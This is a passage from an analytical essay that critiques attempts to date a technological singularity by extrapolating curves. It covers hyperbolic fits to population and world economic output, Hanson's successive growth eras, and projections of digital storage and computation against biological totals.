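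They also argue that real systems change in discrete steps, and that a model with discrete steps has no singularity. As an example, they forecast milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after their singular year of 2058. The argument works if the steps have a fixed length, such as a year. But in their example each step lasts until the next milestone, and the steps get shorter by about a third each time (30 years, 20, 13, and so on). Those steps add up to a finite time, so the forecast, if continued, would reach a singularity in about 2103, or 2083 with the dates corrected. Choosing a stepwise curve over a smooth one therefore moves the date by 45 years.

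### How four predicted phases moved the date to 2106

*A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020) uses a related method and suggests 2106 as a possible date for the technological singularity. That is almost eighty years later than the dates Korotayev derived from Modis and Panov.

The expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022), shows where the extra decades come from. It divides the last 40,000 years into four eras of production instead of listing separate events. The eras are hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" era that began in 1955. Each era is much shorter than the one before it, but all have six phases that take up similar proportions of the era. The first phase, for instance, takes up between 28% and 33% of each era.

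With only the phases that had ended by 1995, the method gives a singularity in 2018. The paper then adds four phases predicted from the proportions of earlier eras: 1995 to 2030, 2030 to 2055, 2055 to 2070 and 2070 to 2080. This moves the best date to 2106. The curve accounts for 98% of the variation in both cases.

The four added points are assumptions, so most of the 88-year difference between the two dates was assumed. The unchanged fit isn't evidence for the later date either, because a hyperbola will fit well if the predicted phases shorten in the same way as earlier ones. The last observed phases fit the 2018 curve badly. The phase from 1929 to 1955 lasted 26 years, and the next one lasted 40 when it should have been shorter.

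The authors explain the interruption with their theory of cycles. They expect technological progress to stay relatively slow until the 2030s, then accelerate as ageing populations create demand for new medical technology, and slow again around 2100 as older societies become more conservative. Like Korotayev's earlier dates, 2106 marks a slowdown. The first test will be whether progress accelerates in the phase they date from 2030.

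### A hyperbola fitted to AI progress

Data collected year by year avoid some of the problems of memory, but fitting a hyperbola to them can still give a meaningless date. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, demonstrates this half in jest with five measures of AI progress. For each measure, he tests how well a hyperbola fits at many possible singularity dates. If the data curve towards a finite date, the fit should be best at that date and get worse on either side.

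| Measure | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models | None | Scores level off as they approach 100% |
| Text processed per dollar | None | A straight line fits better, after conversion to logarithms |
| Time between major model releases | None | A straight line fits better |
| Share of code written by GitHub's Copilot | None | Two data points, which any hyperbola can fit |
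| Research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI, over the previous 12 months | A Tuesday in 2034 | The only series with a best date |

For the other measures, the fit keeps improving as the singular date moves further into the future. A hyperbola with a very distant singular date is almost a straight line over a few years, so the calculation returns the latest date the search allows. Combining all five measures doesn't solve this. When Pedersen corrected three wrong exam scores, the date stayed the same to the millisecond, but without the papers the fit gave no date.

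The papers measure how much researchers write about surprising behaviour in AI, which is closer to a list of noteworthy events than to a measurement of what machines can do. Pedersen jokes that people's excitement is accelerating while machines improve at a constant rate. The claim about machines is wrong for at least one of his measures, text per dollar. He fitted a straight line to its logarithm, which means it grows exponentially.

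## Dates drawn from the history of world economic output

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, but the world economy went on growing by several per cent a year as people became richer. Gross world product is therefore a natural quantity to extrapolate after population. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose it for his 2020 model because he thought output was a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate.

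### Twelve thousand years of estimates

Roodman calculates world output by multiplying population by output per person. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. All amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also estimated output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for many later dates. Between the early dates, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption is doubtful for the Black Death, after which historians think European incomes rose. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

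For most of the period, the population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the model, quotes their remark that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but their compilers copied and adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Roodman took a rough scale of error from a climate-modelling database: 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

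### A hyperbola with random shocks

A plain hyperbola has no room for wars, plagues or lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Roodman therefore added randomness to the growth law itself. With Y for output and k for the feedback exponent, his equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+k) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+k))·dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth law, and s is its strength. The second allows for a steady loss or gain, such as the wearing out of buildings and skills. The last adds a random shock at every instant, where dW is a random step that averages zero and σ sets the size of the shocks.

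Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. If X = Y^(−k), then X follows a random process that mathematicians had already studied and economists use in finance. As output rises, X falls, and when X hits zero, output is infinite. Yakovenko's plot of 1/N uses the same transformation with k = 1. The solution gives the probability of every possible output at a later date and the probability that X has reached zero by then.

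Roodman estimated the constants by maximum likelihood. For any choice of constants, the equation determines how probable each recorded output was, given the one before it. He chose the constants that made the whole series most probable. The preferred version uses 35 observations and gives k = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. A model with a constant growth rate fits the data far worse.

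Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty. It did affect the timing. In a sample of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. But starting from the output of 2019, the probability of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it is 2047.

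Roodman's 95% range, 16 years either side of 2047, allows for error in estimating the median. Individual histories also vary around the median. With the constants fixed at their best values, his formula puts 90% of explosions between about 2039 and 2059. Neither range accounts for the chance that the equation is wrong.

### How far the date moves

Most of the alternatives below come from the same paper and the same equation, with one change in the data.

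| Data used | k | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, every tenth year from 1950, and 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Every year from 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year from 1950, and 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year from 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Old figures lowered, by 63% in 10,000 BCE and less later | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Old figures raised, nearly threefold in 10,000 BCE and less later | 0.62 | 2043 |
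| Preferred data, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Output per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date if the growth law is right. Cutting the oldest figure by almost two thirds delays the predicted explosion by three years. Dropping all the data from before 10,000 BCE delays it by six years, or by 13 if the recent data are annual.

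The treatment of the years since 1950 matters much more. With annual data, most observations come from a period of fairly steady growth, so k falls and the date moves to 2073. Roodman uses every tenth year because output tends to rebound after a bad year and slow after a good one, and these short swings would hide the long-term feedback. That is a fair reason, but he only "mildly" prefers this version, which gives 2047, 26 years earlier.

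DeLong's reconstruction makes the date nine years earlier. He estimated ancient incomes from the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when most of the world was rising above subsistence. He also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected both steps, the second because goods had improved before 1800 too. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's figures without the extra factor and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put k near 1.

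Output per person gives the earliest date among the series that run to 2019, but the equation describes it badly. Incomes hardly rose for thousands of years and then shot up, so the fitted k is very high, and the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. French incomes, which Roodman used to represent the richest economies, cause the same problem. He thinks a one-variable equation suits total output better, because people can reinvest output but not a ratio such as output per person.

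The version that ends in 2000 puts the explosion 31 years later, in 2031. Extending it to 2019 moves the predicted date to 2047, which is still 28 years away, so the predicted wait shrank by only three years over those 19 years.

### Growth since 1950

World growth has not followed the curve since the mid-twentieth century. In the table below, the growth rates up to 2019 are calculated from Roodman's series. The last column uses the waiting-time formula in reverse to give the growth rate required by the model's median wait from the output at the start of each period.

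| Period | Actual growth a year | Growth on the fitted curve at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 2000s | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | About 3% | 6.6% |

As with population, growth ran ahead of the curve for some decades and then fell behind it. Roodman found the same pattern by fitting the model only to earlier data and checking where each next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 were all low. If the equation were right, high and low results would come in no particular order, so these runs of high and then low results count against it.

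Since Roodman's paper, world output has continued to grow more slowly than the fitted curve. It fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, rose by more than 6% in 2021 and has since grown by a little over 3% a year. It is now roughly a fifth larger than in 2019, whereas on the fitted curve it would be about 70% larger.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because the model's random shocks are large. Roughly 15% of simulated histories grow that slowly over those seven years. Restarting the fitted model from 2026 output moves the median date only from 2047 to about 2051. But if growth stays near 3%, the date will move about seven months later every year, and refitting the constants would probably delay it further.

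Alexander puts the end of the acceleration at about 1960. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times. Until about 1960, the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that, if extended, would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. The growth rates in the table fit this account, since they peak in the 1960s. Part of that peak came from postwar recovery and from poorer countries catching up, so it exaggerates how fast the most advanced economies could improve.

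Roodman thinks the slowdown could still be a pause of a century or so. His series contains earlier ones, such as 1200 to 1400, when world output didn't grow. But American output per person has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, which would be a long pause. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) goes further, finding that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. In the notation used here, that means k = −1 for productivity.

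Alexander's suggestion that AI could restart the acceleration doesn't conflict with any of these figures. But the date would then depend on when machines can do research and how much they add to growth, which can't be estimated from data on ancient farm output.

### Why Roodman takes the infinity seriously

Roodman bases his case for acceleration on economic theory as well as on the fit. In his example, an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four within a generation, output rises to four units, because twice the labour, capital and skills double it and better technology doubles it again. The economy can then reinvest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36.

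Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it. Roodman objects that this assumes steady growth instead of explaining it. When he lets every input respond to output, growth usually either explodes or dies away. In one pair of simulations, every input except population starts at 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy takes off around 1800, and the second never escapes poverty.

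The argument shows that acceleration needs no unusual assumptions, but it doesn't establish how strong the feedback is today. The simulations keep the shares of output that people reinvest fixed, even as the economy changes radically. Roodman lists this, along with the time inventions take to spread, among the reasons not to take the infinity literally.

A third reason is that production uses up natural resources. Roodman added to his model a stock of resources that slowly renews itself and that economic activity depletes. The economy still takes off, about a thousand years earlier than it did without this change, but resources then collapse and output falls to almost nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. That conclusion is much easier to defend than the year 2047, but it is consistent with a collapse as well as a boom.

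### How Johansen and Sornette reached 2052

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette derived a date of 2052 from world population, DeLong's estimates of world output and several share indices. Fitting simple hyperbolas gave later dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares and 2067 for the S&P 500. They considered these later dates unreliable because the data fluctuate so much around the curve.

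Their solution was to treat the fluctuations as part of the pattern. They added a wave to the hyperbola:

p = A + B·(T − t)^β + C·(T − t)^β·cos(ω·ln(T − t) + φ)

Here T is the singular year, t is the calendar year, and the other letters are constants. Because the wave depends on the logarithm of the time left until T, its peaks get closer together as T approaches. Physicists have found such waves in materials about to break, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them in stock markets before crashes.

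For population, the best fit gave 2056 and the second best 2079. The fit was then repeated on seven altered versions of the data, most of them missing a few of the earliest or latest points. Seven of the eight fits gave dates within 10 years of 2052, the exception being the version that ended in 1970. This 10-year margin therefore measures how much the date moves when a few points change, and it leaves out the second-best solution.

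The economic evidence is weaker than the agreement on a date suggests. For world output, Johansen and Sornette tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found all three satisfactory, so the output data did not single out one date. The Dow Jones did give a date, 2053, but only five fits met their conditions on the constants, and they discarded most of the others. Fitting a wave as well as a curve makes it easier to match accidental bumps, and two thousand years of population estimates contain few data points to guard against that.

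The fit to the Dow Jones also forecast that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it is still far below 100,000. The first forecast was only a few years early, but the predicted acceleration after that did not happen.

### Hanson's sequence of growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson explained a similar history without a hyperbola. In his account, growth is exponential for long periods, each of which ends when a faster kind of growth takes over. The faster sector is a tiny part of the economy for a while, but it keeps its own growth rate as it expands and eventually determines the growth rate of the whole economy.

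Hanson used DeLong's output series with different population figures for the period before farming. His preferred model combines the eras with a formula whose extra constant allows each changeover to be sudden or gradual. For two sectors of size x and y, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is simple addition. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero makes it very slow. Hanson got 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. He got 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farm tools.

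| Era | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

Hanson estimated the speed of a next era by assuming that it would grow faster than the industrial era by one of the factors in the last column. This gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He estimated when it would start by assuming that the industrial era would last for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era had. By that rule, the new era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A simpler model, which added four eras together, gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. It gave 2162 if the growth of brains counted as a precedent.

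The predicted speed of growth depends heavily on the version of the model. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years, with the change coming within about fifty years. The abstract of Hanson's later version suggests a doubling time of days within the next century, but says the evidence is weak. Three speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and the first comes from comparing animal brains with human output.

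Growth in his industrial era also seems too fast. In the preferred model, the old and new kinds of growth count equally in 2020, which implies that the world economy should have been growing by 5% to 6% a year by then. It has grown by about 3% a year.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps

The hyperbola that best fit Hanson's data reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for his model of successive growth eras. The comparison favors his model because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has about three. Roodman's test doesn't show which model is right either. It rules out a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but it would also do so if growth had followed a few constant rates with jumps between them.

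In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether growth had risen steadily with the size of the economy between the start of farming and the twentieth century. When he fitted population data up to 1700, he got an exponent k between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, but he said the data were too poor for this to count for much. In the discussion below the post, Roodman objected that the paper mostly tested whether k equals 1, although any k above zero leads to a singularity.

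Christiano preferred to compare growth over long stretches. If output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. No historian believes it rose that much, and in Roodman's series it rose about 49-fold, so growth must have sped up. Christiano conceded that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would imply an earlier rise of about a hundredfold, which is far more plausible.

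The starting date matters as much. In 10,000 BCE hardly anyone farmed, so Christiano's comparison includes the change from hunting to farming, which both sides accept. From 5000 BCE to the year 1, output in Roodman's series doubled about every 950 years, and from then until 1500 it doubled about every 830 years. Those rates roughly fit Hanson's single farming era. The case for continuous acceleration before 1500 is therefore weak, though this doesn't prove that growth was steady, since the rate varied widely within each period.

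After 1500, growth appears to speed up more gradually. Output would take about 370 years to double at the pace of 1500 to 1700, 130 years at the pace of 1700 to 1820, 80 years at the pace of 1820 to 1870 and 33 years at the pace of 1870 to 1913. Garfinkel replied that a slow changeover between two eras could also produce this pattern. He also pointed to a one-off cause of early growth, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The numbers are uncertain even for recent times. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

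They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed differences between farming and industrial economies, including fossil fuels, education, financial institutions and organised research, and argued that growth depended more on such things than on size. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made all the items change together. Garfinkel thought something had, citing the economic historian Robert Allen. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the resulting industries supported more education and research. This explains why several changes happened together in one country, but leaves open how much the earlier growth of world population and trade contributed to them.

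Garfinkel considered the two accounts about equally plausible, and the evidence does not seem to justify a stronger conclusion. The choice between them affects when growth could accelerate again more than whether it could. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* observes that a history of jumps raises the question of whether another jump is possible. Christiano's forecast was only "maybe, maybe not", based on the rule that a big acceleration tends to come within a few doublings of output. Roodman noted that a sequence of ever faster eras could also end in a singularity if each new era arrived sooner than the last.

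If output follows a hyperbola, the date of the singularity can be calculated from the current level of output, but there is no such formula if output grows in jumps. A comment on *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that no one knows much about the time between transitions. Roodman's series covers only two, farming and industry, so there is only one interval from which to guess the length of the next.

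## Dates drawn from the growth of stored information

Records of digital information go back only a few decades, but they don't depend on guesses about ancient incomes. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates how much the world's devices could store, send and compute between 1986 and 2007. Other researchers have since extrapolated such figures to estimate when digital storage will match the information in all the DNA on Earth, or when the planet will run out of atoms to store data on.

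### How Hilbert and López counted the world's information

Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies, including books, vinyl records, X-ray film, hard disks and mobile phones. For storage, they multiplied the number of each kind of device by its capacity, then corrected for compression. A 100-kilobyte file that software can shrink to 50 kilobytes without losing information counts as 50. They applied the best compression methods of 2007 to every year, because an uncorrected count would miss the extra information that better software lets the same disk hold.

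| Quantity | World total in 2007 | Growth a year, 1986 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes | 23% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10^19 bytes sent | 28% |
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second | 58% |

The storage total measures capacity, as if every disk were full, and it counts each copy of the same film separately. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) uses slightly revised data and puts annual growth at 25% for storage and 61% for general-purpose computing.

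In *Information Quantity*, Hilbert (2018) extended the storage series to 2014, when storage reached 4.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). This raised average growth since 1986 to about 30% a year, which implies that storage grew by 47% a year between 2007 and 2014, nearly twice as fast as before. Hilbert drew partly on other researchers' estimates for those seven years, so some of the acceleration may come from the change of method.

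### When storage would match the DNA of all living things

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, start with about 5 zettabytes of digital storage in 2014. Their endpoint is the amount of information in all the DNA on Earth. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the group's average genome size and got a total of 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. A base pair has four possible values, so one byte can hold four base pairs, and the total is 1.325 × 10^37 bytes.

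That is 2.65 × 10^15 times the storage of 2014, or about 51 doublings. Gillings and colleagues give a growth rate of 30% to 38% a year but only one waiting time, about 110 years. The waiting-time formula for exponential growth gives:

at 38%: ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1.38) = 35.51 / 0.322 = 110 years

at 30%: ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1.30) = 35.51 / 0.262 = 135 years

So the published figure is right only for the fastest growth in their range. Counting from 2014, the year of the starting value, the dates are 2124 and 2149. Counting from publication in 2016 makes them two years later. Other growth rates from the same line of research move the date further:

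| Growth a year | Source of the rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Top of the range in Gillings and colleagues | 2124 |
| 32% | Their statement that storage doubles every 2.5 years | 2142 |
| 30% | Bottom of their range | 2149 |
| 25% | Hilbert and López's revised figures for 1986 to 2007 | 2173 |
| 23% | Hilbert and López's original figures | 2186 |

The amount of DNA affects the date much less. Landenmark and colleagues give an error of about two thirds in either direction, but the low end of that range makes the date only about four years earlier, and the high end makes it two years later.

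Deciding what counts as information has a far larger effect. Landenmark and colleagues count every copy, so each cell of an oak tree adds a whole oak genome to the total, because they argue that even genetically identical organisms interact with their surroundings in different ways. If each species counted only once, ten million species would need only a quarter of the storage that existed in 1986, even if every genome were as long as the longest known, about 65 gigabytes. On this count, storage passed the DNA of living things long ago, whereas counting every copy moves that date to the next century.

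Gillings and colleagues use both ways of counting. They write that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of a human adult, which is true if you count one copy of the genome. Hilbert and López had counted the copies in all 60 trillion cells and got about 10^22 bytes, twice the world's digital storage in 2014.

### Why the comparison might matter

Gillings and colleagues place digital technology in a series of major evolutionary transitions. Each transition gave life a new way to store and pass on information, as when DNA replaced RNA or humans developed language. They argue that digital information now has the properties that made those transitions possible. It copies itself with very few errors, some of it spreads while the rest disappears, programs can recombine it, and AI can act on it. People and digital systems might then compete, or merge into a "superorganism" with a division of labour.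 They connect this merger with the technological singularity.

The speed of the change also impressed them. By their account, life took about a billion years to get from DNA to complex cells, but people moved nearly all their recorded information into digital form in under 30 years.

These are reasons to study how people and digital systems affect each other, but they don't explain why anything should happen when two totals become equal. Copying, selection and recombination work at any size, and Gillings and colleagues believe the transition is already under way. In UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, Hilbert says the merging of humans with the digital world has "passed the point of no return". If that is right, the transition began at least a century before the date their calculation gives.

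The total amount of stored information also doesn't measure what machines can do. An hour of televised football takes up more storage than the text of an encyclopedia, and storing more of either doesn't teach a computer to reason. Hilbert made a similar point about computing power in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, saying that a computer that performed as many operations as the brain would not necessarily be as intelligent. More data can help AI systems learn, but how much it helps depends on what the data contain and on the learning method, and the storage total reflects neither.

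### Vopson's "information catastrophe"

The physicist Melvin Vopson extended a different quantity, the data people create each year. Vopson (2020), in *The Information Catastrophe*, adds up all the bits created from now on:

N = (N₀ / f)·((1 + f)^(n+1) − 1)

Here N₀ is the number of bits created in the first year, f is the yearly growth rate and n is the number of years. Vopson sets N₀ at 7.3 × 10^21 bits and asks when N will reach 10^50, roughly the number of atoms on Earth. Solving for n gives:

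n = ln(f × 10^50 / N₀) / ln(1 + f) − 1

| Growth a year | Vopson's wait | Wait from the formula | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1,200 years | 1,265 years | 3285 |
| 20% | About 340 years | 346 years | 2366 |
| 50% | About 150 years | 157 years | 2177 |

Raising annual growth from 20% to 50% makes the date almost 190 years earlier. The starting value has a smaller effect, although it was far too low. Vopson took it, about 0.9 zettabytes a year, from a 2012 book. The market research firm IDC put the data created in 2018 at 33 zettabytes, according to StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020). Starting with 36 times as much data makes the date about 20 years earlier at 20% growth.

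Mann (2020) reports in *Half the atoms in the planet could be digital data by 2245* that Vopson thought these growth rates somewhat conservative, because IDC had estimated growth at 61% a year. That figure seems to be a mistake, since IDC expected data creation to rise from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025, which is 27% a year. Vopson's formula gives a date of 2154 with 61% growth and 2285 with 27%.

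The number of atoms is a strange limit for a running total of data created, since people delete most of that data. The planet could also store more bits than it has atoms. César Hidalgo, in Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?*, applies a formula by the physicist Seth Lloyd and finds that Earth could hold up to 10^56 bits. Using that limit instead would push the date back by about 76 years at 20% growth. Hidalgo concludes, unlike Vopson, that Earth's "hard drive" is almost empty. If people kept creating 10^21 bits a year, filling it would take far more than a trillion times the age of the universe, but at 20% growth it would take about 420 years.

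Vopson's energy calculation shows that growth would have to slow before the atoms ran out. Physics sets a minimum energy for creating or erasing a bit. No device comes near that minimum, but even if every device reached it, 20% annual growth would, in about 246 years, require as much power as the whole world uses today. That is a century before the bits would outnumber the atoms. Vopson accepts that such growth is unsustainable and that the total could level off. The calculation is more useful as an argument against centuries of exponential growth than as a forecast.

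He also estimates that half of Earth's mass would be digital information after 495 years at 20% growth or 225 years at 50%. The estimate assumes that a stored bit has mass, a hypothesis that no experiment has confirmed.

An earlier energy forecast, *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014), gave a much closer date. It argued that the Internet would need all the world's electricity by 2062, before any singularity could arrive. The essay assumes that stored information doubles every two years and that computing already uses 2% of the world's electricity. If energy use grew in step with information, it would rise fiftyfold in about 11 years, and the crisis would have come around 2025. The essay's percentages for 2045 and 2062 instead lie on a straight line that rises by two points a year, so the 2062 date doesn't come from the exponential growth of information.

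### A logistic curve with no singularity

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, tried to show that data creation would level off without any crisis. He fitted two curves to yearly figures for 2006 to 2012, the last of which were still forecasts. The exponential curve grows by 50% a year and would have the world creating more bits than there are particles in the universe by 2342. Makarenko considered this absurd and preferred a logistic curve:

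V = 13,202 / (1 + 390.8·e^(−0.4514·(t − 2002)))

V is the data created in year t, in exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), and the ceiling is 13.2 zettabytes a year. On this curve, data creation reaches half the ceiling in 2015 and 90% of it by 2020.

Both curves fit almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 for the exponential and 0.9999 for the logistic. Seven points from the early part of a logistic curve aren't enough to locate its ceiling. Makarenko's other argument for a ceiling was that people are the main source of data and world population will stabilise. But machines also produce data, and *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) cites an estimate that connections between machines would make up about half of all network connections by 2022 or 2023.

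The ceiling failed within five years:

| Year | Logistic curve | Exponential curve | IDC's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.7 zettabytes | 12.7 zettabytes | 16.1 zettabytes |
| 2018 | 10.3 zettabytes | 28.4 zettabytes | 33 zettabytes |
| 2025 | 13.0 zettabytes | 480 zettabytes | 175 zettabytes (2018 forecast) |

The exponential curve did much better up to 2018, but IDC's forecast for 2025 was already far below it. Makarenko may still have been right that growth would slow, but he was wrong to think that such a short series could show when.

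### Growth in storage since 2016

The world creates far more data than it stores, so the dates based on DNA need a separate check against storage capacity. IDC (2020) estimated the world's installed storage capacity at 6.8 zettabytes in 2020, up 16.6% from 2019, and forecast growth of 17.8% a year up to 2024. The title of a later report, cited in IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, gives 7.9 zettabytes for 2021, up about 16% again.

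The growth rates in Gillings and colleagues' 2016 paper would have produced 31 to 48 zettabytes by 2021. Part of the gap between that range and IDC's figure exists because IDC doesn't make Hilbert's adjustment for compression. The growth rates are easier to compare, and IDC's are about half of those in the 2016 paper.

Figures for storage sold to businesses and data centres show when growth slowed. Shipped capacity grew by 30.5% a year from 2010 to 2021 (Furthur Market Research, 2022), a figure that supports the rate Gillings and colleagues assumed. But *Sustainable Preservation of Enterprise Data* (Furthur Market Research, 2024) records that growth had already dropped to about 19% in 2017 and 2018. *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before* (Monroe, 2025) puts it at about 16.4% a year from 2020 to 2025.

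Monroe expects generative AI to raise growth to about 25% a year until 2030, but thinks manufacturing limits, costs and energy rules will keep that rate from lasting. So far, AI has also made storage harder to get. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026) report that manufacturers are prioritizing more profitable memory products. Spending on storage systems rose by a third in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but customers got less capacity for their money. IDC expects no real relief before 2028.

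If storage grew 17% a year from 7.9 zettabytes in 2021, it would match the information in the world's DNA in about 2244, which is 120 years later than the date given by 38% growth. A few years of slow growth can't show what will happen over two centuries, but they remove much of the support for the earlier date.

### Counting computation instead of storage

General-purpose computing grew more than twice as fast as storage in Hilbert and López's data, so it catches up with biology sooner. The endpoint again comes from Landenmark and colleagues, who estimate that cells would carry out about 10^39 operations a second if they were copying all the DNA on Earth into RNA at the usual speed of 30 base pairs a second. The table below starts with the world's devices in 2007, except for the row on network traffic. That row is Lingam and colleagues' own forecast, which compares Internet traffic in 2017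 with the chemical signals that bacteria and similar microbes exchange.

| Technology | Growth a year | Biological endpoint | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 23% | All DNA | 2192 |
| Network traffic | 26% | Signals between microbes | 2113 |
| General-purpose computers | 58% | Copying of all DNA into RNA | 2109 |
| All computers, including graphics and embedded chips | 81% | Copying of all DNA into RNA | 2079 |
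| General-purpose computers | 58% | Nerve impulses in all human brains | 2047 |

Using general-purpose computing instead of storage brings the date forward by 83 years, and including specialised chips brings it forward by another 30. Changing the endpoint from DNA to brains puts the date within two years of Kurzweil's. Choices within a single set of measurements can therefore account for most of the difference between a date in the 2040s and one in the late twenty-second century.

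These endpoints are rough. Cells use only a small part of their DNA at any time, and if the true share is 1%, computers would catch up ten years earlier. Copying one letter of DNA is also very different from executing a computer instruction.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Lingam and colleagues cite a forecast by the technology company Huawei that the world's computers, including those used for AI, will perform about 10^23 operations a second in 2030. If Hilbert and López's series for general-purpose computing is extended at 58% a year, it reaches about 2 × 10^23 in 2030, close to Huawei's figure. Their total for all chips, extended at 81% a year, reaches more than a thousand times Huawei's figure. The units differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap, so the 2079 date looks too early.

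Computation is still a better guide to machine ability than storage, because a machine has to process information to do anything with it. But a worldwide total includes phones, game consoles and office computers that no one will combine into one AI system. A forecast of transformative AI requires estimates of how much computation one developer can use to train one model, and how much that model would need.

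## How the biological anchors model turns brain estimates into a date

The earliest forecasts of this kind left out training and compared a computer's speed with the brain's. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, although Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that computers reached Moravec's projected speed two years early and that his estimate of 10^13 operations a second for the brain was close to recent ones.

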